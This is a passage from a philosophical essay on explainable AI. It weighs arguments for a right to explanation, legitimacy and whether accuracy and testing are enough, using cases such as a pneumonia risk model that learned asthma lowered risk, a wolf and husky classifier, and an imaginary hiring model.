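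The right then requires only that someone acting for the decision subject understand the rule and the reasons for it well enough to challenge them. The subject herself does not have to find the rule sensible, or even follow all of it. The bank with the pear rule could meet much of this demand by disclosing the rule and its test results for an expert to examine. It would have more trouble with the causal explanation. The applicant could easily switch to apples, but there is no reason to think this would make her more likely to repay.

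People who need experts to explain decisions depend on those experts. Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that when governments publish technical details about their algorithms, they give power to the specialists who can interpret those details, often employees of the companies that built the systems. These specialists have their own interests, and they decide what to simplify and what to leave out. Vredenburgh has caseworkers and advocates in mind, not contractors, but she too leaves people relying on experts whom the institution may be paying. In criminal legal aid, the state also pays for the expert, but the lawyer's duty is to the defendant. Without a similar duty to the person seeking an explanation, a free expert might do little more than defend the institution's decision.

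Vredenburgh also acknowledges that knowing why an office refused a benefit cannot help someone overturn the refusal unless they can appeal. She adds that it is sometimes better to reduce people's need to advocate for themselves. For instance, if poorer people can only get an education by borrowing, giving them other ways to get one may help them more than detailed advice on how to satisfy a lender.

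### Power that citizens can check

The second main argument holds that those who exercise power over citizens owe them an account of how they use it, even if no one wants to appeal a decision. One version comes from the tradition of public reason associated with John Rawls. According to Binns (2018), whom Huang and Grote quote, "rules, institutions and decisions need to be justifiable by common principles", rather than by controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. A welfare office could defend a scoring rule by saying that help should go to those who need it most, but not by saying that idleness is a sin.

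Binns's standard is stricter than Vredenburgh's, which requires only the rule and some information about why it is appropriate, whether or not every reasonable citizen would accept it. Pamuk objects that Binns's standard puts the test of a good justification beyond political dispute, so that citizens receive justifications passively when they should be arguing about them. She would let a government defend an algorithm by appealing to its own partisan values, as long as the public could understand the defence, contest it and hold the government to account.

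Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, also puts less weight on whether everyone could share the reasons and more on whether they are on the public record. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people cannot do the same in return. Good results are not enough to justify it. Except where the stakes are overwhelming, the powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, which in a democracy comes from the citizens' authorisation. Lazar argues that neither condition is met unless citizens can establish that it is, which they can do only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

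The step that needs defending is from "citizens cannot tell whether the power is legitimate" to "the power is not legitimate". Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of the result. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell the constable from an impostor, so the order gives you no reason to obey. The town has failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret. Lazar similarly claims that people who can't tell whether those in power are treating them as equals do not have an equal relationship with them, even if the treatment is fair.

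The example of the constables is persuasive about authority, since an official whom nobody can identify cannot do the job. It shows less about whether people need to understand how a decision system works, because citizens could know exactly who had authorised a model without knowing why it scores people as it does. To support that need, Lazar relies more on collective self-determination. He compares a society that governs itself by systems it cannot understand to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Such a person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

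The explanations Lazar has in mind cover much more than the model's calculations. Citizens should be able to find out:

- which rules the system applies, and whether it has any business applying them (Robodebt did not);
- what data went into it, and whether those data are proper evidence for the decision;
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally accurate model, would have given a different result;
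- who made the choices in its design, and who authorised them to do so.

He thinks officials must be able to explain any decision on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow, but they need not send everyone an explanation of every decision. Explaining how the whole system works is often enough. If publicity would let people game the system or endanger a military operation, officials can give the explanation in confidence to the citizens' representatives. Private firms owe less explanation when they merely operate with society's permission than when they govern on its behalf, as social media platforms do when they enforce copyright law. The argument therefore applies fully to a welfare agency but less strongly to an ordinary bank.

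Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, denies that legitimacy requires explainable systems, even in the public sphere. Some tools that look for early signs of suicidal thoughts, or recommend treatment for stubborn depression, may work well even though nobody can explain how. Citizens might demand that doctors know how such a tool reaches its results, which Da Silva thinks raises the same difficulties as other calls for explainable AI. Or they might demand reasons for allowing the tool to be used at all, which a regulator can give by testing it rigorously, without explaining how it works. Da Silva defends this approach for lower-risk tools at least, and does not deny that explanation methods can help a regulator examine a tool.

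Lazar and Da Silva both let representatives or regulators do much of the checking, so their views are closer than they appear. They differ over what the checkers must know. For Da Silva, it can be enough to know that the tool is safe and effective. Lazar replies to arguments of this kind that justifying a result does not show whether the right people reached it in the right way. That reply is stronger for detention or welfare than for medicine, where, as Lazar notes, trials can measure how well a treatment works and doctors and patients usually want the same thing.

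### When experts have to make themselves understood

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that demanding explanations can also make decisions worse. Public oversight requires experts to justify what they do to non-experts. But non-experts can't assess many of an expert's real reasons, either because doing so takes years of study or because the reasons rest on trained perception, as when an experienced paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. Experts therefore feel pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can understand, and this distorts what they say and do.

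The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that transparency encourages people to disguise their real reasons. Nguyen thinks it can also change their decisions. Members of the US Congress once accused the National Endowment for the Arts of mishandling money because the plays it funded sold too few tickets. If nobody could check ticket sales, officials under such pressure might keep choosing plays for their quality and invent commercial reasons for their choices. Because ticket sales are public, they would have to choose plays likely to sell, though they could still pick the best of those. In the worst case, they would forget about quality and consider only sales.

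Charities have had similar trouble. For years the rating service Charity Navigator rated charities chiefly by how little they spent on administration. Donors used this measure, which was easy for outsiders to understand and seems good at first glance. But it was a poor guide to what charities achieved, and it pushed them to employ too few people to do their work properly.

Nguyen's argument applies to the people who build and use a model, because a finished model does not change its calculations under scrutiny. Developers who expect to defend every feature in public may drop features that predict well but sound odd. SCHUFA's switch to a much shorter list of criteria may be an example, in which case any loss would be in accuracy.

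IMPACT raises a different problem, because scoring teachers is a way for outsiders to assess expert work. If the score measured teaching poorly, explaining it fully would have helped teachers pursue the wrong thing. Vredenburgh's preference for causal explanations partly answers this worry, since such explanations direct people towards what produces the real goal and away from the proxy. But an institution can give these explanations only if it knows what produces good teaching.

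Nguyen still supports some oversight of experts, because secrecy protects corruption and bias as well as skill. He thinks close oversight is most justified when the experts are likely to abuse their position and the overseers are careful and well-intentioned. He expects oversight by other experts to do less damage than oversight by the public, though it will not reassure anyone who distrusts the whole profession. His argument is therefore a reason to choose the audience for an explanation carefully, but it does little to justify a city dismissing teachers without telling them why.

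### Who should receive which explanation

Vredenburgh's argument supports giving explanations to the person the decision is about, with an expert's help where she needs it. The explanations should cover the rule, the main reasons for it and what people can do to succeed under it. The argument is strongest where an institution can seriously harm her and she has some means of appeal. Lazar's argument supports giving explanations to the political community or its representatives, mostly about the system as a whole, including who built it and on whose authority. It would entitle the citizens of Washington to know how IMPACT worked, but would not by itself entitle each teacher to an explanation of her own score. Binns's version adds that the reasons must be ones citizens could share, while Da Silva's reading requires only good public reasons to permit the tool.

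None of these arguments requires a rule to seem sensible to a lay person before it can be used. Pamuk comes closest, with the example of a parent who learns that an algorithm rated her child as high risk because of her postcode or shopping habits. The parent might be able to use this information to get the decision reversed, but it would not make the decision seem appropriate to her. As a remedy, Pamuk would have the government explain, in terms the public can follow, why it set the system up to predict what it does, how well the system does so, and who gains and loses from its use. She does not insist that the rules themselves be intuitive.

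## The argument that accuracy and testing are enough

Da Silva would let a regulator approve some medical tools on the strength of rigorous tests, without an explanation of how they work. Other philosophers go further and hold that doctors, officials and the people they decide about can do without explanations too, as long as the results are good. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, disagrees with them, but traces their position to a respectable idea about procedures, which Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, yet it is a just procedure if it reaches the right verdict often enough. Applied to models, the argument runs as follows:

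1. What matters about a way of making decisions is how good its outcomes are, including how fairly they fall on different groups.
2. Tests can show how good a model's outcomes are, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. So nobody needs an explanation of the model to decide whether to use it.
4. The most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, so insisting on explanations can mean using a worse model.
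5. Institutions should therefore use the most accurate model they can get, whether or not anyone can explain it.

### Medicine without explanations

The argument is most persuasive in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they used lithium for decades without knowing how it affected mood. Explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

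In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London applied this lesson to AI. According to Buijsman, London thinks putting explainability ahead of accuracy is unwarranted in fields where little is known about the underlying causes, because a less accurate model misses some patients' diseases and sends others for needless tests. Suppose an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90. A hospital that chooses the readable model will miss five more cancers in every hundred, which is hard to justify to those five patients.

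This reasoning depends on finding out whether the model was right. A hospital can usually learn eventually whether a patient had cancer. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its test results are therefore weakest for the people it refused, who are the most likely to complain.

### A demanding sense of "reliable"

A high score on a test is only part of what some defenders of opaque models ask for. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a model's results if a reliable process produced them. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is usually right, even though they can't follow its calculations. The formal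 version compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | an unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

The inequality implies that a reliable system is more likely to be right than a lucky one, but not how much more likely. Someone still has to decide how often dose-AI must be right before a hospital uses it.

To tell reliability from luck, Durán and Jongsma rely on four indicators:

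- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experiments;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications;
- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and using such systems;
- expert knowledge.

The last of these can rule out a model that passes its tests. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test and still not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. Credit experts might reject the pear rule on similar grounds. So this version of the argument does require a model's inputs to make sense, but to experts rather than to the public. Experts can also be wrong, as those who believed in radical mastectomy were.

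Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation programs solve the problem they are meant to solve. Users need some reason to believe the explanation, and the program that produces it may be just as opaque as the one it explains. Eventually, users have to fall back on evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as a further indicator of reliability.

Durán and Jongsma also deny that a reliable result is enough to determine what a doctor should do. Suppose a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it, which is much less than the five-step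 argument needs.

### Looking for discrimination in the outcomes

A model could be accurate overall and still discriminate, and many people want explanations so that they can catch this. But according to Buijsman's summary, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and that developers can correct it without being able to explain the model. If a bank approves 80% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, for example, an auditor can see the gap without knowing how the model decides.

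*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes a case that supports Krishnan. A system for recognising cancerous moles outperformed dermatologists but did badly on patients with dark skin. Explaining its individual decisions would not have revealed this, because the system wasn't counting skin colour as a reason for or against cancer. It was less accurate for those patients, which one can discover by comparing its error rates across skin colours.

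Outcomes are less useful for explaining why a gap exists. The bank's auditor would still have to find out whether the two groups differ in ways that are legitimately relevant to repayment. A model can also treat an individual badly without any gap between groups. If pear buyers were spread evenly across the population, the pear rule would pass Krishnan's check, but the woman refused a loan under it could still object that the bank should not judge her by the fruit she buys.

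Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, makes the related objection to London that reliability isn't the same as trustworthiness where people expect due process. By contrast, nobody needs to know how a pill works if it is safe and effective and doctors know when to prescribe it. Cheon uses the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in which a trustworthy person is competent and also treats the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to act as they expect. A model can at most be competent, so the people and institutions around it have to meet the second condition. Cheon argues that they can't show a decision was fair if they don't know what it was based on.

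Cheon treats explainability as a duty that other duties can outweigh, and accepts that greater accuracy may outweigh it in medical diagnosis. Cheon and London therefore largely agree about medicine, which is London's subject, but they disagree more about courts, hiring and loans.

### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins thinks the debate wrongly demands explanations from AI in general, when the need for one depends on the decision. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be silly to require that children be explainable in general, since only some of what they do calls for a reason. He thinks the same of AI. A loan refusal needs an explanation whether a person or a machine makes it, but a move in a board game doesn't.

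Robbins would also exempt some serious uses. One system that listens to emergency calls recognised cardiac arrest with 93 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds faster. He argues that it can't do harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the system reports one. That would undo the argument, since some patients would then be worse off.

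Robbins argues that explainable machine learning serves no purpose even for decisions that do need reasons. Suppose a learned model explains each of a bank's loan decisions. The explanations are useful only if someone at the bank can tell good reasons from bad ones, for example by accepting an applicant's ratio of debt to savings as a reason but not her height. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program that anyone can inspect. If it doesn't know, it can't use the explanations to judge the decisions. When a learned model finds an unfamiliar consideration, such as a link between eye colour and a disease, researchers can test the link and then add it to an ordinary program.

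The dilemma does not account for the difference between knowing which considerations may count and knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that income, card use and loan size are proper things to consider without knowing how to combine them, and learning algorithms are meant to work that out. People can also recognise an unacceptable reason without a complete list of acceptable ones. Robbins's advice does suit the pear rule, which is on neither list, although testing whether pears predict default would not settle whether a bank may use them.

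Robbins adds that explanations should go to the person using the model, because a loan applicant can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio was bad enough to justify a refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant may need background knowledge too, but that this doesn't show she can do without an explanation.

### Whether people are any easier to explain

Defenders of opaque models often accuse their opponents of a double standard. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions have to meet an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises to attack it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second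 is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In experiments by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. We may understand other people's reasons no better. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues blame the double standard on a mistaken belief that we understand how people decide.

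Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts the experiments but thinks they leave out how people commit themselves to the reasons they give. When participants later chose again between the same faces, they kept choosing the one they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. A recruiter who turns someone down for lack of experience can expect criticism if she then hires somebody with none, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave.

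A program that explains a model's decisions does not make the model follow the reasons it gives. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, in a population where age and ethnicity are correlated. The explanation program wrongly gives age as the reason, and the model keeps using ethnicity until a programmer notices. A human official who cited age would be under some pressure to start relying on it.

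This is a real difference, but it helps future applicants more than the person already refused. If a loan officer invents a reason after refusing someone, applying it to the next customer doesn't make it the reason for the first refusal. Peters also notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency, and infers that they mostly keep to their stated reasons. That is weak evidence about banks, because a refused applicant sees only one decision and can't compare it with others. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and knows of no study that has tested which kind of explanation better predicts later decisions.

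In a later article, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli says that human beings, like neural networks, are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. He argues that an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough to judge a decision, provided it also lets people track what the system does. Peters's reoffending model would fail that condition whenever an offender's age and ethnicity pointed to different predictions.

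Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI with specialists. Lay people can't follow a structural engineer's reasoning, but it is reasonable for them to drive over the bridge the engineer designed. The comparison is helpful but limited, because other engineers can check the calculations for a bridge, whereas there may be nobody who can follow a large neural network. Trust in the network therefore has to rest on something other than experts checking its reasoning.

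Even if people and models were equally opaque, Hill's second premise would not automatically follow. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that in two kinds of situation, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. We could also demand more transparency from both people and algorithms, which fits Vredenburgh's right to explanation.

### Whether explanation costs accuracy

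The fourth step of the argument assumes that accurate models are hard to explain. There is little evidence that this is true in general, although Robbins describes a conflict between accuracy and explainability as widely acknowledged. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, and reports that they found no clear tendency for models that score higher on explainability to be less accurate. Of the two decision trees trained on German credit records, the readable one did better. This small example shows that added complexity can make a model worse, but not that a short tree would beat the best opaque model.

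A developer who wants an explanation can build a model that people can read, which may lose some accuracy. Or she can attach an explanation program to an opaque model, which leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe them wrongly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). In a passage that Peters quotes, Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Peters adds that Rudin doubts readable models are always less accurate.

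A difference in accuracy on test data may also shrink or grow in use. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it hinders efforts to ensure that a model will work beyond the cases it learned from, or makes it harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the cancer system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A readable model that scores slightly lower might be safer if it lets doctors see that it won't suit their own patients.

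Critics have called the preference for explainable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. By itself, this is a poor answer to a patient whose cancer the interpretable system missed, but it is a better one if doctors would otherwise leave the more accurate system unused.

### An accurate model and an accurate decision

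Buijsman tries to refute the argument by assuming, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings, a model usually advises a person who makes the final decision, so the outcomes depend on how that person uses the advice. The decisions may therefore be more or less accurate than the model.

Buijsman's evidence comes from experiments on people working with models. In one, by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer from a model that was 86 per cent accurate and could change their own. They earned extra money for each correct answer. They got 55.5 per cent right without the model and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time, and Buijsman concludes that they did not benefit from its accuracy.

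The figures are hard to reconcile. There were only two possible answers, so every switch either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one. The model was 30.5 percentage points more accurate than the participants. If they switched in 28 per cent of disagreements, equally often whether the model was right or wrong, their accuracy should have risen by 28 per cent of that gap, to about 64 per cent. A slight fall would make sense if the model was right about only half of the reviews they saw. In that case, refusing to switch would not have hurt their accuracy, and the experiment would be poor evidence that people waste good advice.

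Other studies give Buijsman firmer support. Ming Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent, a difference of only six percentage points. Feedback on the model's performance helped somewhat, but people who had seen it get everything right later agreed with it only 85 to 90 per cent of the time, and those who had seen it get 55 per cent right still agreed about 75 per cent of the time.

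People can also rely too much on AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates using AI. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system spent less time on the task, clicked on fewer items and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. Experienced recruiters did better than novices when the system was weak but worse when it was good, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves.

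A study of 758 management consultants in 2023 found something similar. On a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants using it gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of colleagues without it. A short training session made this worse, with trained users 29 per cent behind and untrained users 16 per cent behind. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models might well solve that problem, but their users would still have to recognise which tasks a model fails at.

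A defender of accuracy could respond to Dell'Acqua's result by saying that if recruiters make worse decisions than the model advising them, the employer could remove the recruiters. On this view, human oversight reduces accuracy, and opacity has little to do with it. Buijsman points out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but someone who cared only about outcomes might want to change that law.

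His second argument is harder to avoid because it applies even when the model makes the decision alone. A system's accuracy at launch does not show how quickly anyone will find and correct its mistakes. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess. Most errors are subtler, and an institution may learn of them only when people contest its decisions. The CJEU held that people can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for a decision.

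Buijsman admits that existing explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He thinks this is because the methods don't yet give users any real understanding of the model, and he expects better explanations to help. A few studies suggest that explanations do help when they are designed to make the model's answer easy to check. So his case for explainable models rests partly on explanations that nobody can yet provide for most opaque systems. He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, someone who judges only by outcomes has no reason to reject it. The case for explanation would then have to rest on informed self-advocacy and legitimacy.

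### Explaining the decision instead of the model

A strict requirement to explain models would keep many accurate systems out of hospitals and public offices. Buijsman avoids this by requiring that someone be able to explain the final decision, whether or not anyone can explain the model. An institution can then use an opaque model as long as the reasons for the decision don't depend on its output. He describes three arrangements of this kind:

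- A system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, and can explain it without mentioning the system.
- In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each set of images independently. If either saw signs of cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement found more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists.
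- A health insurer's model pays the claims it scores highly. An employee examines all the others without any help from the model, and can give reasons for each rejection.

The insurer's arrangement would suit the bank from the first section. Applicants who scored above 0.70 would get their loans automatically. The woman who scored 0.64 would go to a loan officer, who would decide based on her income, her card use and the size of the loan, without seeing her score. If the officer refused her, she could dispute the officer's reasons.

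But the officer may be a worse judge of repayment than the model, so the bank could lose accuracy on the hardest cases. The model would also still determine who gets a loan without further questions and who has to satisfy an officer, and nobody could tell the applicant why she was in the second group. The bank would need Krishnan's comparison of outcomes to discover whether that group contained too many people of one race or sex. And the officer's reasons would help the applicant only if they were the real ones, which Johansson's experiments with photographs give some reason to doubt.

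## How intuition turns an explanation into a moral verdict

A loan applicant who learns the real reasons for a refusal still has to judge whether they are good reasons. According to Zerilli, most research on explainable AI aims to help people make that judgement. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that once people can interpret a model, they can at least discuss whether it is acceptable to rely on the features that drive its results. Selbst and Barocas, who quote her, argue that such discussion usually rests on intuition, though people seldom notice.

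### The argument

Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a model describes its rule, meaning which features it uses and how they affect the result.
2. To judge the rule, people also need to know why it holds and whether it is acceptable to decide on that basis.
3. The description contains neither of these, so people usually supply them by intuition.
4. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have thought of.
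5. Intuition has little to offer on patterns of that kind.
6. So intuition fails where people most need a way to judge.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she uses 80 per cent of her credit limit. She will probably supply reasons the bank didn't give: people close to their limit are short of money, people who are short of money miss payments, and a lender may fairly take that into account. If the bank had cited her fruit purchases instead, she would have had no such reasons to supply and would probably have called the rule absurd.

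Regulators reason the same way. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve told banks not to rely on statistical tests alone, and to have experts "check the intuition behind the outcomes". The later advice that lenders look for a "nexus" between data and creditworthiness applies the same check to individual features.

Selbst and Barocas do not want people to ignore their intuitions. A model has only its training data, while people can draw on other experience to spot a pattern that can't be right. Intuition also suggests rival explanations, which people can argue about. But intuition can also lead people to reject a true pattern because it is unfamiliar, or to accept a false one because it fits what they already believe.

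The third premise is a claim about how people behave. Selbst and Barocas support it by examining how scholars and regulators argue, not by testing people, so their case depends heavily on their examples.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

The best known example comes from a research project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

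The researchers also tried a program that wrote its findings as readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The records did contain this pattern. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Using the pattern to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because the hospital would have withheld the care that made the recorded risk low. Past records could show P(death | asthma, usual care), which was low, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know P(death | asthma, sent home), which is much higher.

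The team, which included physicians, caught the problem because they could understand the rule and it contradicted what their medical knowledge led them to firmly expect. The rule was counterintuitive, not nonintuitive. They could also find out why the pattern had arisen, and so they saw that it was no reason to send anyone home.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still decided against the networks because they could not tell what other patterns might need removing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, where anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

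Their caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a newer kind of model that is both accurate and readable. Apart from a final conversion into a probability, it is a sum:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each term can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can inspect, redraw or delete it without changing the others. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed the lung disease and chest pain patterns in the 1990s. A later talk from the team, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered risk, and that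 nobody noticed because the rule-writing program had produced no such rules.

The asthma case is therefore good evidence that intuition can catch a dangerous rule, but only if someone can read the rule. It also shows that the verdict depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model is good for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and "correcting" the asthma term would make its estimates worse. People who find the rule obviously wrong are assuming that doctors will use it to choose treatment, and for that use they are right.

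Intuition would also have helped less if the pattern had been weaker. Suppose intensive care had brought the death rate among asthma patients down to 12 per cent, slightly above the average of about 11 per cent. The model would then have predicted a slightly higher risk for patients with asthma. Doctors would have found this sensible, even though the model would still have badly underestimated the danger of sending those patients home.

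### Snow, and how easily a story comes

In another much-cited example, a model classified photographs as showing wolves or huskies. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined it with LIME, the feature attribution method described earlier. Selbst and Barocas report that LIME showed the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background.

Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why people find this example so convincing. Everyone recognises snow, knows that it is not part of a wolf, and can think of a reason for the mistake, which is that photographers are more likely to find wolves in snowy places. But while writing about the case, they found that they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow, and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling if the huskies had been the ones in the snow, since huskies pull sleds.

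This anecdote about two people is a reason to be wary of explanatory stories, but it gives less reason to doubt the verdict that the model is bad. A model that identifies animals by the snow behind them is bad whichever animal was in the snow. Selbst and Barocas could therefore forget the direction of the error and still be right to reject the model. But they could not learn from the story why the error had occurred, since they would have accepted the opposite explanation just as readily.

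Caruana and colleagues show how readily experts produce such stories. In their model, cancer raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, and they offer several reasons, including drugs that suppress the immune system and frailty in the last stages of the disease. The risk also jumps at about age 67, and they suggest that patients who had retired at around 65 might have become less active or had different health insurance. They find a second jump, at 86, harder to explain, but suggest that doctors may treat people over 85 differently or that the jump may be an accident of the data. The risk seems to fall above age 100. They attribute this to the small number of patients that old, but add that a few people may have genes that help them survive into extreme old age.

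They treat all this as conjecture and propose retraining the model on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists. A story like this is harmless when researchers use it to decide what to check, but it becomes a problem when people accept it without checking.

### A pattern with no story

To show the limits of intuition, Selbst and Barocas imagine that the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors have expectations about how asthma and pneumonia are related because both affect breathing, but skin cancer has no such evident link to pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas think that it would be wrong to dismiss the pattern as an accident of the data, but that even an expert would be unable to explain it.

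The example is weaker than they need it to be, because some of the reasons that Caruana and colleagues gave for cancer in general, such as drugs that suppress the immune system, could apply to skin cancer too. A determined expert would probably come up with an explanation. Whether a pattern counts as strange depends partly on how hard people try to explain it, so strangeness is an unreliable basis for a rule. The jump at 86 is a better example, because researchers who knew the data well tried to explain it and were not satisfied.

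It is also uncertain how much of the value of machine learning lies in strange patterns. Selbst and Barocas themselves note that credit models tend to use features with an obvious connection to default, such as past payments. In the pneumonia data, the readable model beat logistic regression by about 0.014 in AUC. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into bands for the logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the readable model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01. So most of its advantage came from using familiar measurements in finer detail.

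This weakens the fourth premise but does not show that intuition is an adequate check. Doctors know that the risk of dying from pneumonia rises with age, but they have no intuition about whether it should rise by 0.20 or 0.35 on the model's scale. So even when every feature in a rule makes sense, intuition may not be enough to check the whole rule.

### Making the employer explain

Some legal scholars would treat the use of a model as unlawful if the model disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas attribute this view to Pauline Kim and to Grimmelmann and Westreich, whose *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2016) presents it as the judgment of an imaginary court in a city of talking animals.

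The city's police department hires officers with a model trained on its personnel files. The model predicts each applicant's later job performance from thousands of facts, and the department hires those who score at least 120. It does not use species. It does use musical taste, and in one case an applicant gains 1.8 points for preferring a particular pop song. Since adopting the model, the department has hired almost no herbivores. The parties agree that four officers represent the whole of the data:

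| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The model is right on average, since officers who score 100 have an average performance of 100 and those who score 150 average 150. But the score contains no information beyond the officer's diet. If these four applied today, the department would hire Bert and turn away Charles, who is the better officer. The law would forbid the department from openly hiring only carnivores, even though they perform better on average. The model may be doing the same thing indirectly, by using songs and other details to identify carnivores.

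Grimmelmann and Westreich would therefore require the employer to explain why scores correlate with performance, not just prove that they do. They have good reasons to place this burden on the employer, who holds the data and chose to use the model, while a rejected applicant can examine neither. If liability depended on what the employer knew, employers would have a motive not to investigate. Looking for an explanation may also lead to a better model. If officers who like fast songs do well because they are keen to exercise, the department could measure that keenness directly.

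The proposal also applies only when an algorithm produced the model and the model disadvantages a protected group, so it is narrower than a general ban on strange rules. It would not help the woman refused a loan under the pear rule if pear buyers were equally common in every protected group.

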